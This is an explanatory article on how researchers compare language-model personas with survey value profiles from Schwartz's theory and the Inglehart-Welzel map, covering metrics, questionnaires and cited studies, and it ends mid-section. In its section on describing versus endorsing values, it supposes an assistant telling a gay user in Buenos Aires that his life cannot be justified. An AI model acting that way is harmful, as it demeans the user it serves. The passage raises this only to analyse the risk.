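# Aligning language-model personas with Schwartz's basic values and the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map

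## What it means to match a persona to a value profile

A large language model can answer a questionnaire in the character of someone else, such as a retired teacher in Ghana or a strong Republican from Texas. Since about 2023, researchers have tested how closely such answers match what real people of that description tell survey interviewers. When the questions concern values, researchers compare the answers with a value profile, which is a set of scores for how much a person, group or country prizes each of several values. Most of these scores come from two frameworks, Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values and the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes. Researchers call good agreement "alignment", by which they mean statistical resemblance. This is narrower than the word's usual sense in AI research, where an aligned system does what people want.

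### Models, prompts and personas

A language model is a large neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, divide training into two phases. In pre-training, developers have the network predict the next token across an enormous body of books, articles and websites. In post-training, they adjust it on a smaller set of human-written examples and human ratings. Instruction tuning, which is part of post-training, gets the model to answer a survey question rather than continue it with another survey question, as it may do after pre-training alone.

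A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. It doesn't change the network, but the probability of each word the model writes next depends on it, so the words "answer as a person from Argentina" can shift the answers. The character described in the prompt is called a persona. Some personas consist only of a country's name, a method known as country prompting, while others are a paragraph long. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) uses a longer, demographic persona for a simulated Singaporean. The prompt describes a survey researcher's visit in 2020, then gives the person's age, sex, citizenship, marital status, children, home language, education, religion and ethnicity.

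A value persona describes what a person values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) creates each persona by turning a real respondent's survey answers into short descriptions. Developers can also retrain the model instead of using a persona prompt. OpinionGPT, for example, has a separate set of adjusted weights for each of eleven groups, and its developers trained the "German" set on a Reddit forum where people ask Germans questions.

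### What psychologists mean by a value

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Someone who values honesty, for example, values it at work, in sport and in politics. Nearly everyone likes both success and fairness, but people differ in which one they give up when the two conflict.

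An attitude has a particular object, such as a party, a law or a group of people. A norm is a rule about how to act in a given kind of situation. A trait is a lasting disposition, such as shyness, and it can conflict with a person's values, as when a timid man prizes adventure. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, separates traits from values on the grounds that people justify their actions by their values, whereas a trait at most explains an action.

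Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* relates people's values to one of their attitudes, how far they agree that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. More than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3 rated their agreement and completed a scale of basic values. Those who prioritized conformity and tradition tended to agree less, while those who prioritized hedonism and universalism (Schwartz's name for tolerance and concern for all people and for nature) tended to agree more.

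Many surveys infer values only from attitudes of this kind, which Schwartz considers risky because different values can lead to the same opinion. A person may rank free speech first among national goals because he is tolerant, or because he belongs to an intolerant fringe group and fears the government. Answers also depend on the wording of the options. Replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" in a four-item question devised by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart substantially changed how many people counted as materialists. An index based on choices among four national goals is still one of the ten indicators behind the cultural map. A persona that matches a country's position on the map therefore largely matches attitudes from which researchers infer values.

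### One question, from survey to comparison

Both frameworks rely mostly on rating scales, in which the respondent picks one of several ordered options. The World Values Survey (WVS), a series of national surveys in about 100 countries since 1981, uses a four-point scale for national pride and ten-point scales for whether some kind of conduct is justifiable. Interviewers survey a representative sample of the country's adults, about 2,600 people in the seventh American round. Analysts weight the answers to correct for overrepresented and underrepresented groups, average them, and combine questions related to the same value. The resulting set of scores is the country's value profile.

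As an example with invented figures, suppose 1,000 people in Argentina rate whether homosexuality is justifiable on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Of these, 200 people answer 1, 100 answer 3, 300 answer 5, 150 answer 8, and 250 answer 10. Their mean answer is 5.7.

A researcher now gives a model the same question, tells it to answer as a person from Argentina, and repeats the request 500 times. The answers vary because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If 100 of the answers are fives, 250 are sixes and 150 are sevens, the persona's mean is 6.1, which differs from the survey mean by 0.4 of a point on a scale that spans nine points. By that measure, the persona matches the survey closely. But 45 per cent of the survey respondents chose one of the two ends of the scale, which the persona never did.

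Comparing whole response distributions (the share of a group that chooses each answer) detects this. One common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it is 2.4 points, six times the error in the mean.

Researchers can also get a distribution from a model by reading the probabilities of the answer options directly, or by asking it what share of a population would choose each option. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, averaged the model's stated shares over ten repetitions, then weighted each option by its share to get a mean comparable with the survey's. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier findings that the methods differ in how well they match people, and that in instruction-tuned models the probabilities often disagree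 with the answer the model then writes. Asking for percentages also tests something slightly different, because the model is describing Argentines instead of answering as one.

A value profile also reflects the year of its survey. Daryani and colleagues found that four recent models placed most of 40 countries near their latest surveyed positions, but the placements tended to lag several years behind.

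### Three targets under one name

A paper that reports alignment may have measured whether the persona matches the group's average position, whether its answers vary as much as the group's, or whether its answers show the same correlations between values. A model can match the group on one of these measures but not the others. In the table, four invented people rate the importance of tradition and of security from 1 to 6, and three simulations each supply four respondents. The correlation runs from −1 to +1 and is positive when people who rate one value highly also tend to rate the other highly.

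| | Tradition | Security | Mean of each | Standard deviation of each | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 5, 4 | 3 | 1.6 | +0.8 |
| Simulation A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | undefined |
| Simulation B | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 1, 2 | 3 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Simulation C | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3, 2, 6, 5 | 4 | 1.6 | +0.8 |

Simulation A gets both averages right, but its four personas are identical. Simulation C has the right spread and correlation but rates everything a point too high. Simulation B's fault is the hardest to detect because its answers to each question, taken separately, exactly match the people's. A test has to compare answers across questions to find that its traditionalists care little about security, while the real ones care a great deal.

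Real models make similar errors. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models repeat an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010 on buying instant noodles. Several models came reasonably close to the average number of packets, but none matched the human distribution as closely as a baseline that ignored the promotion on offer and repeated the pooled human answers every time. Abels and colleagues found the same problem with WVS questions. Their value personas predicted national averages better than country names or demographic details did for most pairs of model and country, but the answers varied much less than people's. Raising the temperature, which evens out the model's probabilities, makes the answers more varied but tends to move the average towards the middle of the scale. The team therefore devised a correction that widens the distribution without changing its mean.

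A method can match people's answers to single questions more closely than another method does and still be worse at matching how those answers correlate. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) compared OpinionGPT with persona prompts on 193 WVS questions for ten groups. OpinionGPT came closer to the human response distributions for eight of the ten groups, but persona prompting came closer to the human pattern of correlations. Both matched that pattern poorly. Persona prompting scored 0.16 and OpinionGPT 0.09, on a scale where two random halves of the human data agree at 0.999. Both methods ran on the same small model, and the correlations were calculated from the averages of ten groups, so the result is little evidence of how opinions are related within one simulated person.

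*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gives better evidence for this, from three American opinion surveys. Its demographic personas were too consistent. Their answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in human samples, and a persona's party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in its answers. Forcing each question's overall distribution to match the human one did not fix this. On one survey, the correlations were still about 1.5 times as strong as in the human sample for one model and 2.4 times for another. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the furthest off of the three models, but it was also the only one that answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

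A simulated sample could reproduce the correlations between answers and still not resemble the actual respondents. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) treats each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measures how far the worst-matched human respondents are from their nearest simulated neighbour. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample comes as close as a second human sample would, and higher scores are worse. On American WVS data, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A baseline that draws each answer separately, in proportion to how often humans gave it, scored 1.16. The baseline has an advantage because it uses the answers of the people it has to match, but it is still a weak baseline because it ignores how each person's answers go together.

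### Rank correlation

For a profile of several values, researchers often report a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. Suppose a country's averages on a six-point scale are 4.8 for benevolence, 4.5 for self-direction, 4.3 for security, 3.9 for tradition and 2.8 for power, and the persona's scores are 5.9, 5.1, 5.4, 4.6 and 1.2. Only self-direction and security change places in the ranking. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks and *n* is the number of values. It ranges from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order, and in this example it is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The correlation is high even though the persona's scores differ from the country's by about one point on average.

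Rank correlation ignores the overall level of ratings. This is partly justified, because Schwartz's theory is about the relative priority people give to values, and people differ in how freely they use the top of a scale. But a rank correlation between two average profiles compares only average positions and does not measure which values go together across people. It can also overstate how well a persona matches a particular country, because most societies put Schwartz's ten values in a similar order. A persona that took no account of its country could still score well.

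### Who wants such personas

The main use for matched personas is survey research. Kumagae and Kaneko, one of whom works for the Japanese advertising group Hakuhodo DY, list estimating opinion, studying how hard-to-recruit groups react, and testing a questionnaire before fielding it. A rough average may be enough for testing a questionnaire, but not for finding out how many people hold an extreme view or whether the same people hold two of them. Abels and colleagues do not want their method to replace human participants where researchers can feasibly ask them.

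Makers of assistants have a different reason to match a persona to a value profile. When Abels and colleagues told Google's Gemma 4 to answer as a typical human, its answers landed among the Catholic European countries on the cultural map. A company with users in Jordan or Ghana may well want answers closer to those users' values, and the easiest thing to try is naming the country in the prompt. The natural target is the national average, but the danger is that the assistant will treat every Jordanian as average.

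A persona that gives personal advice needs a profile of the individual, because the national average is a poor guide to one person's priorities. Someone choosing between a secure job and a freer, riskier one, for example, needs an adviser that knows whether they value security above self-direction. Matching the person's questionnaire answers may not be enough, since a persona can reproduce them and still give advice that conflicts with those answers.

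### Describing values and endorsing them

In the invented Argentine sample, one person in five held that homosexuality is never justifiable. A model that reports this figure is describing the population. The same data can also serve a model that endorses the view, for example by telling a gay user in Buenos Aires that his life cannot be justified because some people around him think so.

A survey can measure a person's own values separately from the values they attribute to their society. In the data behind *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), each participant answered 21 of Schwartz's items and 24 items on culture twice, once for themselves and once for most people in their culture. An instruction to "answer as a person from Argentina" doesn't specify which of these two answers the model should give.

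A good match also doesn't settle whether the values are worth acting on. Adapting a model to its users' country can correct a Western slant that those users never chose, but it can also make a majority's view of a minority the assistant's default. For this reason, *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025; the acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) separately measures how similar a model's answers are to a country's WVS answers and what share of its answers violate at least one article of human rights. A model could come closer to a country's answers while violating more of those articles, and the similarity score alone would show only an improvement.

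## Schwartz's ten values and the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Researchers who test language models for values use Schwartz's theory more than any other, according to the review by Ye and colleagues. Each of its ten values has a distinct goal, which Schwartz derived from three requirements of human life: individuals have biological needs, people have to coordinate with one another, and groups have to survive. Conformity, for example, exists because people can't cooperate for long or hold a group together unless they restrain impulses that would hurt others.

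| Value | Goal | Examples from Schwartz's first questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently, to create and explore | creativity, freedom |
| Universalism | To understand, tolerate and protect all people and nature | equality, protecting the environment |
| Benevolence | To look after the people one is close to | helpful, loyal |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking social rules | politeness, obedient |
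| Tradition | To respect the customs of one's culture or religion | devout, humble |
| Security | To keep oneself, one's relationships and society safe and stable | family security, social order |
| Power | To have status and control over people and resources | authority, wealth |
| Achievement | To succeed by society's standards and show competence | ambitious, successful |
| Hedonism | To enjoy pleasure | pleasure, enjoying life |
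| Stimulation | To have excitement, novelty and challenge | daring, a varied life |

Some of these goals are similar, and Schwartz distinguishes between them. Achievement and power both concern social esteem, but achievement means performing well in front of others, while power means holding a dominant position. Conformity means deferring to people such as parents and bosses, whose demands may change, whereas tradition means deferring to customs from the past. A benevolent person may help a neighbour because he cares, and a conformist may do so because he fears disapproval.

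Schwartz can't prove that his list of ten basic values is complete. To check, he invited researchers in 18 countries to add values they thought the questionnaire had missed. Answers about the added values correlated with the existing values as he expected, and none suggested an eleventh basic value.

### Why the values form a circle

An act that serves one value often works against another. Someone who stays late at the office to win a promotion pursues achievement, and perhaps power too, but doesn't help a friend who needed them that evening. Schwartz (2022) points out that people do pursue conflicting values, but at different times and in different settings rather than in a single act.

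The ten values form a circle in which values that the same act can serve are next to each other and values that conflict are far apart. The table follows the order of the circle, so stimulation, listed last, is next to self-direction, listed first. Tradition and conformity share one wedge because both involve subordinating the self to what others expect. Tradition is further from the center because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the opposite side.

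Two axes summarize the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), or from independence and novelty to order and self-restraint. The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), or from one's own interests to those of others. Hedonism has elements of both openness and self-enhancement, though it was closer to openness in about three quarters of the more than 200 samples Schwartz had studied.

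The order also reflects whether a value protects people from anxiety or expresses growth. This helps explain why power and security are neighbours even though one is selfish and the other largely social. People who feel threatened can try to preserve the existing social order (security) or control whatever threatens them (power).

If the values form a circle, a trait or attitude that correlates most positively with one value should have steadily lower correlations with the values further away in both directions. Age shows this pattern in a representative sample of 5,867 Italians. Its correlation with tradition is +0.26. In one direction, the correlations are +0.23 for conformity, +0.14 for benevolence, +0.13 for universalism, −0.16 for self-direction and −0.29 for stimulation. In the other direction, they are +0.24 for security, −0.07 for power and −0.24 for achievement. Both directions end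 at hedonism, with −0.35. A simulated sample of Italians could match the correlation between age and tradition but still fail to reproduce this pattern, for example if the old and the young valued pleasure equally.

### From ten values to nineteen

Schwartz thinks of the circle as continuous, like a colour wheel, so the borders between values are partly a matter of convenience. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) redrew them to get 19 narrower values. They had found that when a broad value predicted an attitude, it could be unclear which part of the value was responsible. For example, a single security score combines concern for the stability of society with concern for one's own safety. In Italy, Spain and Germany, the first strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, but the second did not predict it at all.

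The refinement splits six of the ten values:

- self-direction into thought and action
- power into dominance over people and control of resources
- security into personal and societal
- conformity into following rules and not upsetting people
- benevolence into caring and dependability
- universalism into concern for all people, protection of nature and tolerance

Schwartz's refined theory adds humility, which earlier questionnaires had counted as part of tradition, and face, the wish to protect one's public image. It does not subdivide stimulation, hedonism, achievement or tradition, although achievement now means success in the eyes of others and no longer includes competence.

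Researchers can still combine the 19 values into the original ten or into the four ends of the axes. They can also recover several of the narrower values from answers to an older questionnaire, as *Applying the Refined Values Theory to Past Data* (2013) did with data from 7,352 people in 13 countries.

### The two questionnaires

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 56 or 57 abstract terms, each with a short explanation. Respondents rate how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Before rating the others, they pick their most and least important values as reference points. Most of the scale is positive because people regard most values as desirable.

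People with little schooling found this difficult, so Schwartz devised the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which never mentions values. Each item describes what a person wants, and in most versions that person is the same sex as the respondent. One item for hedonism reads, "It is important to her to have a good time." The respondent rates how similar they are to this person by choosing one of six answers, which run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Schwartz's team simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

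The questionnaire deliberately asks respondents to compare the portrait with themselves, which keeps their attention on the one or two wishes in the portrait. Schwartz feared that if they instead compared themselves with the portrait, they would think of many things about themselves that it left out and underrate the resemblance.

The PVQ has three main versions. The European Social Survey uses the shortest, with two items for each value and three for universalism. The 57-item version measures the 19 values with three items each. The figures below come from *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021). Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when people give similar answers to the items for one value.

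| | Schwartz Value Survey | PVQ, 21 items | PVQ, 40 items | PVQ, 57 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of each item | Term and explanation | Two sentences | Two sentences | One sentence |
| Minutes needed by 90% of people | 10–20 | 2–5 | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| Average reliability of the ten values | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Samples in which all ten values are distinct | 30% | 79% | 44% | 80% |

The 21-item version has low reliability partly because Schwartz chose items to cover different sides of a value. One power item is about being rich and the other about giving orders, and a person may well want only one of these. The 79 per cent figure also makes this version look better than it is, because its samples all had more than 1,000 respondents from fairly rich countries, whereas most samples for the other questionnaires had between 150 and 300, from both rich and poor countries.

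Each portrait in the 57-item version has only one sentence because a respondent could resemble one half of a two-sentence portrait and not the other. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) gave this version to six language models, with all the items in one prompt.

Researchers don't all number the six answers in the same direction. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, a German study that used the short version, coded "very much like me" as 1, while Rozen and colleagues coded it as 6. Anyone who compares a persona with published data has to check the direction, since reading the scale backwards turns a person's highest priority into the lowest.

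### Centring

To score a questionnaire, researchers average the items for each value. Raw averages are hard to compare between people because people use the scale differently. Suppose one person scores 5.5 on benevolence and 3.0 on power, with an average of 4.5 over all items. Another scores 4.5 and 2.0, with an average of 3.5. On the raw scores, the first person appears to care more about both helping others and being in charge.

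Centring subtracts each person's own average:

| | Benevolence | Power | Average of all items | Centred benevolence | Centred power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Person B | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.0 | −1.5 |

A and B have the same profile on these two values. Both rate benevolence one point above their own average and power a point and a half below it. Schwartz prefers these relative scores because most choices involve a trade-off between values. For example, whether someone gives up a Saturday to help a friend move house depends on how much benevolence matters to them compared with the values they would otherwise have spent the day on.

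Centring removes differences in people's average scores but not in the spread of their scores. A person whose centred scores run from −2 to +2 draws sharper distinctions between values than one whose scores run from −0.5 to +0.5, and Schwartz treats that difference as real. A model that answers 5 to every item gets a centred score of zero on every value, so it has no priorities to compare with anyone's.

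Centring makes a person's scores add up to roughly zero, so if one is high, others have to be low. With ten values of equal weight and equal variance, this constraint makes the average correlation between two values −1/9, or about −0.11, even if people answer at random. Centring alone can't produce the circle, which depends on which pairs of values conflict. Even so, Schwartz and colleagues used uncentred answers when they tested the structure of the 19 values.

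### How a table of correlations becomes a circle

The circle is a claim about how people's answers correlate, and researchers check it with multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of correlations into a map. They correlate every pair of items across respondents, which gives 210 correlations for the 21-item version. A program converts the correlations into distances, with higher correlations becoming shorter distances, and looks for the arrangement of items on a plane that fits these distances best.

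In an invented example with four values, stimulation correlates at −0.4 with conformity, power correlates at −0.4 with universalism, and the other four pairs don't correlate. Subtracting each correlation from 1 gives a distance of 1.4 for the conflicting pairs and 1 for the rest. Four points at those distances very nearly form a square, with conflicting values at opposite corners.

Self-direction, added next, correlates at +0.46 with stimulation and universalism and at −0.3 with conformity and power, so it has to be 0.54 from the first two and 1.3 from the other two. The only point on the page that fits is just outside the side of the square joining stimulation and universalism. As more values are added between neighbours, the square rounds into a circle.

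Real correlations never fit exactly in two dimensions, so the program usually tries to preserve only the order of the distances. It does not require information about which items belong to which value. In the 2012 study, the team did start the program from the theoretical circle, which might have favoured the theory, but a standard starting arrangement gave very similar results.

The researchers then draw boundaries round the items for each value and check whether the regions are in the right order. The boundaries may bend, which leaves some room for judgement. To limit this, Schwartz proposes counting how many times two neighbouring values must swap places to restore the theoretical order. Ten values can be arranged round a circle in 181,440 different orders, and an order that needs fewer than five swaps would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Factor analysis is a stricter test.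 *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* recounts that factor analyses of the 21-item version in several countries could separate only seven values, which also bears on whether countries' scores are comparable.

The same method can show whether a set of personas has human-like values. The orientation of each map is arbitrary, so Rozen and colleagues rotated each model's map to match the human one, then added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. The total ranged from 0.92, when GPT-4 was given the questionnaire with no persona, to 0.10 for some models whose prompts named a value for the persona to hold.

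### Where the circle fits and where it fits less well

By 2003 Schwartz had mapped Schwartz Value Survey responses from 64,271 people in 210 samples across 67 countries, and the maps supported both the ten values and their circular arrangement. But 185 of the samples consisted of schoolteachers or undergraduates, and only 16 were representative of a country or region.

Schwartz and Cieciuch have since tested the 57-item PVQ on answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found that a Chinese translation measured all 19 consistently among 9,590 people.

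The exceptions come mostly from poorer countries. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, in which the two axes were visible but several values were not clearly separated. They suspected that the questionnaire was the cause, because rating abstract words on a nine-point scale is an unfamiliar task for much of the world's population. Results from the PVQ partly support this. It produced much clearer maps in South Africa and Uganda than the older survey had, though a few values still overlapped among Black South Africans and 12-year-old Ugandan girls. The better questionnaire removed part of the problem, but some groups may also organize their values somewhat differently.

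In all 15 samples of the 2012 study, which covered 6,059 people in ten countries, benevolence and universalism had largely swapped places, putting benevolence next to self-direction. This departure from the theory is unrelated to poverty or schooling, and it also appeared in about half of the earlier PVQ samples. The opposition between the ends of each axis is therefore better established than the order of neighbouring values within each end. The fairest comparison for a persona is with a map of the group it is meant to represent, drawn from the same questionnaire, rather than with the ideal circle.

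### A ranking that most societies share

Within any country, people who arrange their values in the same circle can still rank them very differently, but national averages differ much less. Schwartz and Bardi compared three sets of data: 13 representative or nearly representative samples, teachers from 56 nations (about 14,000 people), and students from 54 nations (about 19,000). In all three sets, benevolence ranked highest on average, followed by self-direction and universalism, and power ranked lowest.

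The table gives average ratings from the Schwartz Value Survey, adjusted for differences in how samples used the scale. It also compares Singapore with the average for teachers.

| Value | 13 national samples | Teachers, 56 nations | Teachers, Singapore | Singapore's difference from the 56 nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.67 | −0.01 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 3.97 | −0.48 |
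| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 | −0.16 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 4.71 | +0.46 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 4.56 | +0.39 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.60 | −0.25 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 2.91 | −0.50 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 2.78 | −0.14 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 3.58 | +0.56 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.47 | +0.09 |

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that benevolence comes first because every group needs cooperation among its closest members, and because families teach it early. Agreement across nations is strong. They correlated each nation's average scores on the ten values with the averages for all the other nations, and the mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

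This is why a persona that ignores its country can still seem to match it. A model that always gave the average answer of humanity would correlate at about 0.9 with a typical nation. It would score 0.89 for Singapore's teachers and 0.89 for American students, although those two groups have little in common. American students put achievement and hedonism just after benevolence, and by the published averages their profile correlates with that of Singapore's teachers at only 0.47. (Part of that gap is between students and teachers, not between countries.)

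Actual models come close to this hypothetical model. Rozen and colleagues compared models' rankings of the 19 values with the usual human ranking and found a rank correlation above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt. Their prompt templates gave the persona a name, a job and hobby, a short biography or a dominant value, but never a country.

A better test subtracts the common average first. What distinguishes Singapore's teachers is the last column of the table: more tradition, security and conformity than elsewhere, and less hedonism and self-direction. Tradition stands out most, although it is only seventh in their own ranking, so a look at the ranking alone would miss it. The country-blind model has a zero in every row of that column and would fail. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which sorted the morals that people and GPT-4o drew from stories by Schwartz's values, cites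 earlier findings that cultures differ mainly in how far they endorse the less popular values, such as power. (Schwartz has a separate theory, with different dimensions, for comparing whole cultures.)

The common ranking fits some countries less well, and a high correlation would mean more for those countries. In every Black African sample that Schwartz and Bardi studied, people rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little importance. The African student samples had a mean correlation of 0.73 with the average of the other nations, and Uganda's correlation was 0.57. Unreliable answers in some of these samples probably explain part of the gap but not all of it, because the African nations agreed closely with one another (0.94 among students). A model that gave its Ugandan persona the common ranking would place self-direction near the top, unlike the Ugandan students.

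## How the Inglehart-Welzel map places countries

Most societies rank Schwartz's values in much the same order, but the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map is built from questions on which societies disagree. For example, *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) reports that the share of people who say God is very important in their lives runs from 3 per cent in the most secular countries to 98 per cent in the most religious. A persona that gives the same answers whatever country it represents will therefore be far from many countries on the map.

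The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. People in traditional societies stress religion, national pride, obedience and ties between parents and children, and tend to reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. People in societies with survival values put economic and physical security first, trust strangers less, report less happiness and are less tolerant of foreigners and gay people. People in societies with self-expression values care more about free choice, taking part in politics and quality of life.

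### Why security changes values

The theory behind the horizontal axis is older than the map. In *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, Inglehart (2007) bases it on two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people give priority to what they need and lack, so those who take food and safety for granted put more weight on freedom, belonging and self-expression than those who can't count on them. The socialization hypothesis is that people's basic values largely settle before adulthood. If both are right, a country's values change slowly after it becomes rich, as generations who grew up secure replace those who didn't.

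Inglehart's first evidence came from 1970 surveys in six Western countries, which asked people to choose the most important goals for their country. He called those who chose order and stable prices materialists, and those who chose free speech and more say in government postmaterialists. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, but postmaterialists were the larger group among those aged 18 to 25.

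Two findings count against critics' suggestion that people might simply become more materialist as they age. First, Inglehart and Welzel followed the same birth cohorts through surveys that repeated the question almost every year until 2000, and none was more materialist at the end than at the start. All the cohorts became more materialist when inflation rose, but the change reversed afterwards. Second, the young and the old hardly differ in poor countries without much economic growth.

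The theory concerns people's sense of security, and income is only a rough guide to that. For instance, Inglehart would not expect Kuwait to be especially postmaterialist, because its wealth is unequally shared and its government is less effective than those of other rich countries.

The vertical axis reflects the earlier of two changes in Inglehart and Welzel's version of modernization theory. The move from farming to industry brings bureaucracy and secularization, and shifts people from traditional to secular-rational values. The later move from industry to services and knowledge work brings self-expression values. Neither change is inevitable or permanent, and economic collapse reversed both in most of the Soviet Union's successor states during the 1990s.

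### Why rich countries still differ

The United States and Sweden are both wealthy, but they are more than two points apart on a map about four points high, mostly because Americans are much more traditional. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart and Baker (2000) used surveys of 65 societies to show that values changed with economic development, but that Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian and communist pasts left differences that development did not remove.

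Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, estimated the size of these differences. They predicted each society's position from its income per head, the share of its workers in industry or services, and its years under communist rule. They then calculated how far, on average, each cultural zone's societies deviated from their predicted positions. The table gives these average deviations, along with the position of one society from each zone in the 1999–2001 surveys.

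| Cultural zone | Departure, survival to self-expression | Departure, traditional to secular-rational | Example (horizontal, vertical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant Europe | +0.54 | +0.59 | Sweden (2.22, 1.60) |
| English-speaking | +0.58 | −0.72 | United States (1.64, −0.53) |
| Catholic Europe | +0.05 | −0.19 | Italy (0.93, 0.18) |
| Confucian | −0.49 | +1.25 | Japan (0.68, 1.84) |
| Orthodox | −0.50 | +0.40 | Russia (−1.86, 1.08) |
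| Latin America | −0.03 | −0.49 | Mexico (0.58, −1.47) |
| South Asia | −0.29 | −0.44 | India (−0.50, −0.53) |
| Islamic | −0.71 | −0.53 | Jordan (−1.01, −1.57) |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.45 | −0.95 | Zimbabwe (−1.33, −1.46) |

Communist rule made societies more secular, which places them higher on the map, but also more concerned with survival, which places them further left. In the same model, 45 years of communist rule is associated with a difference of about 0.8 in each direction. A decade after reunification, eastern Germany was still 0.27 higher than western Germany and 0.60 further left.

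Heritage matters more than wealth on the vertical axis, but less on the horizontal one. Economic factors alone explain 33 per cent of the differences between societies on the vertical axis, and cultural zones alone explain 56 per cent. On the horizontal axis, economic factors alone explain 76 per cent and cultural zones alone explain 53 per cent. The two overlap, because some cultural zones, such as Protestant Europe, are also rich. Together they explain 76 per cent of the vertical differences and 79 per cent of the horizontal ones.

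Inglehart and Welzel predicted the 1999–2001 positions of 64 societies using only how each society's people earn their living, who ruled them and which zone they belong to. The average error was about 0.36 on each axis, or between half and three quarters of a point in distance on the map. The predictions were just as accurate for the 12 societies that the project had not surveyed before. A persona that lands a full point from its country is therefore less accurate than these predictions were on average.

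### From the first map to the 2023 version

Inglehart published the first version of the map in 1997, using surveys of 43 societies from around 1990. He called the right-hand end of the horizontal axis "well-being" rather than "self-expression". By 2000, when Inglehart and Baker added more societies, both axes had their present names. Inglehart and Welzel revised the map in 2005. The World Values Survey has redrawn it after each round of surveys, most recently in February 2023.

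Countries have mostly kept their relative positions on the map, although nearly all rich countries have moved towards self-expression. Inglehart and Welzel report that countries' scores in successive survey rounds correlate at 0.95 on the horizontal axis and 0.92 on the vertical. Other survey programmes give similar results for some of the underlying attitudes, even with different scales. For example, average life satisfaction in 97 countries correlates at 0.94 between the values surveys and the Gallup World Poll.

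The zones are less exact than the countries' positions. Researchers assign countries to zones by religion, language and history, and the Institute for Futures Studies warns on its *World Values Survey* page that the published maps are drawn by hand and therefore approximate. The Islamic and sub-Saharan zones in the table above had also become a single African-Islamic zone by the World Values Survey's *Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map* (2020), which put Turkey and Jordan together with Ghana and Zimbabwe. A persona in the right zone may therefore still be far from its country's position.

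The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), which announced the latest version, described movement towards the upper right as part of an "emancipatory moral progression". That is a judgement about which values are better, but the coordinates record only how people answered the survey. A persona that moves up and to the right has therefore improved only if the move brings it closer to its country's position.

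### The ten questions

Ten indicators determine a country's position. The table follows the grouping and wording in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values*.

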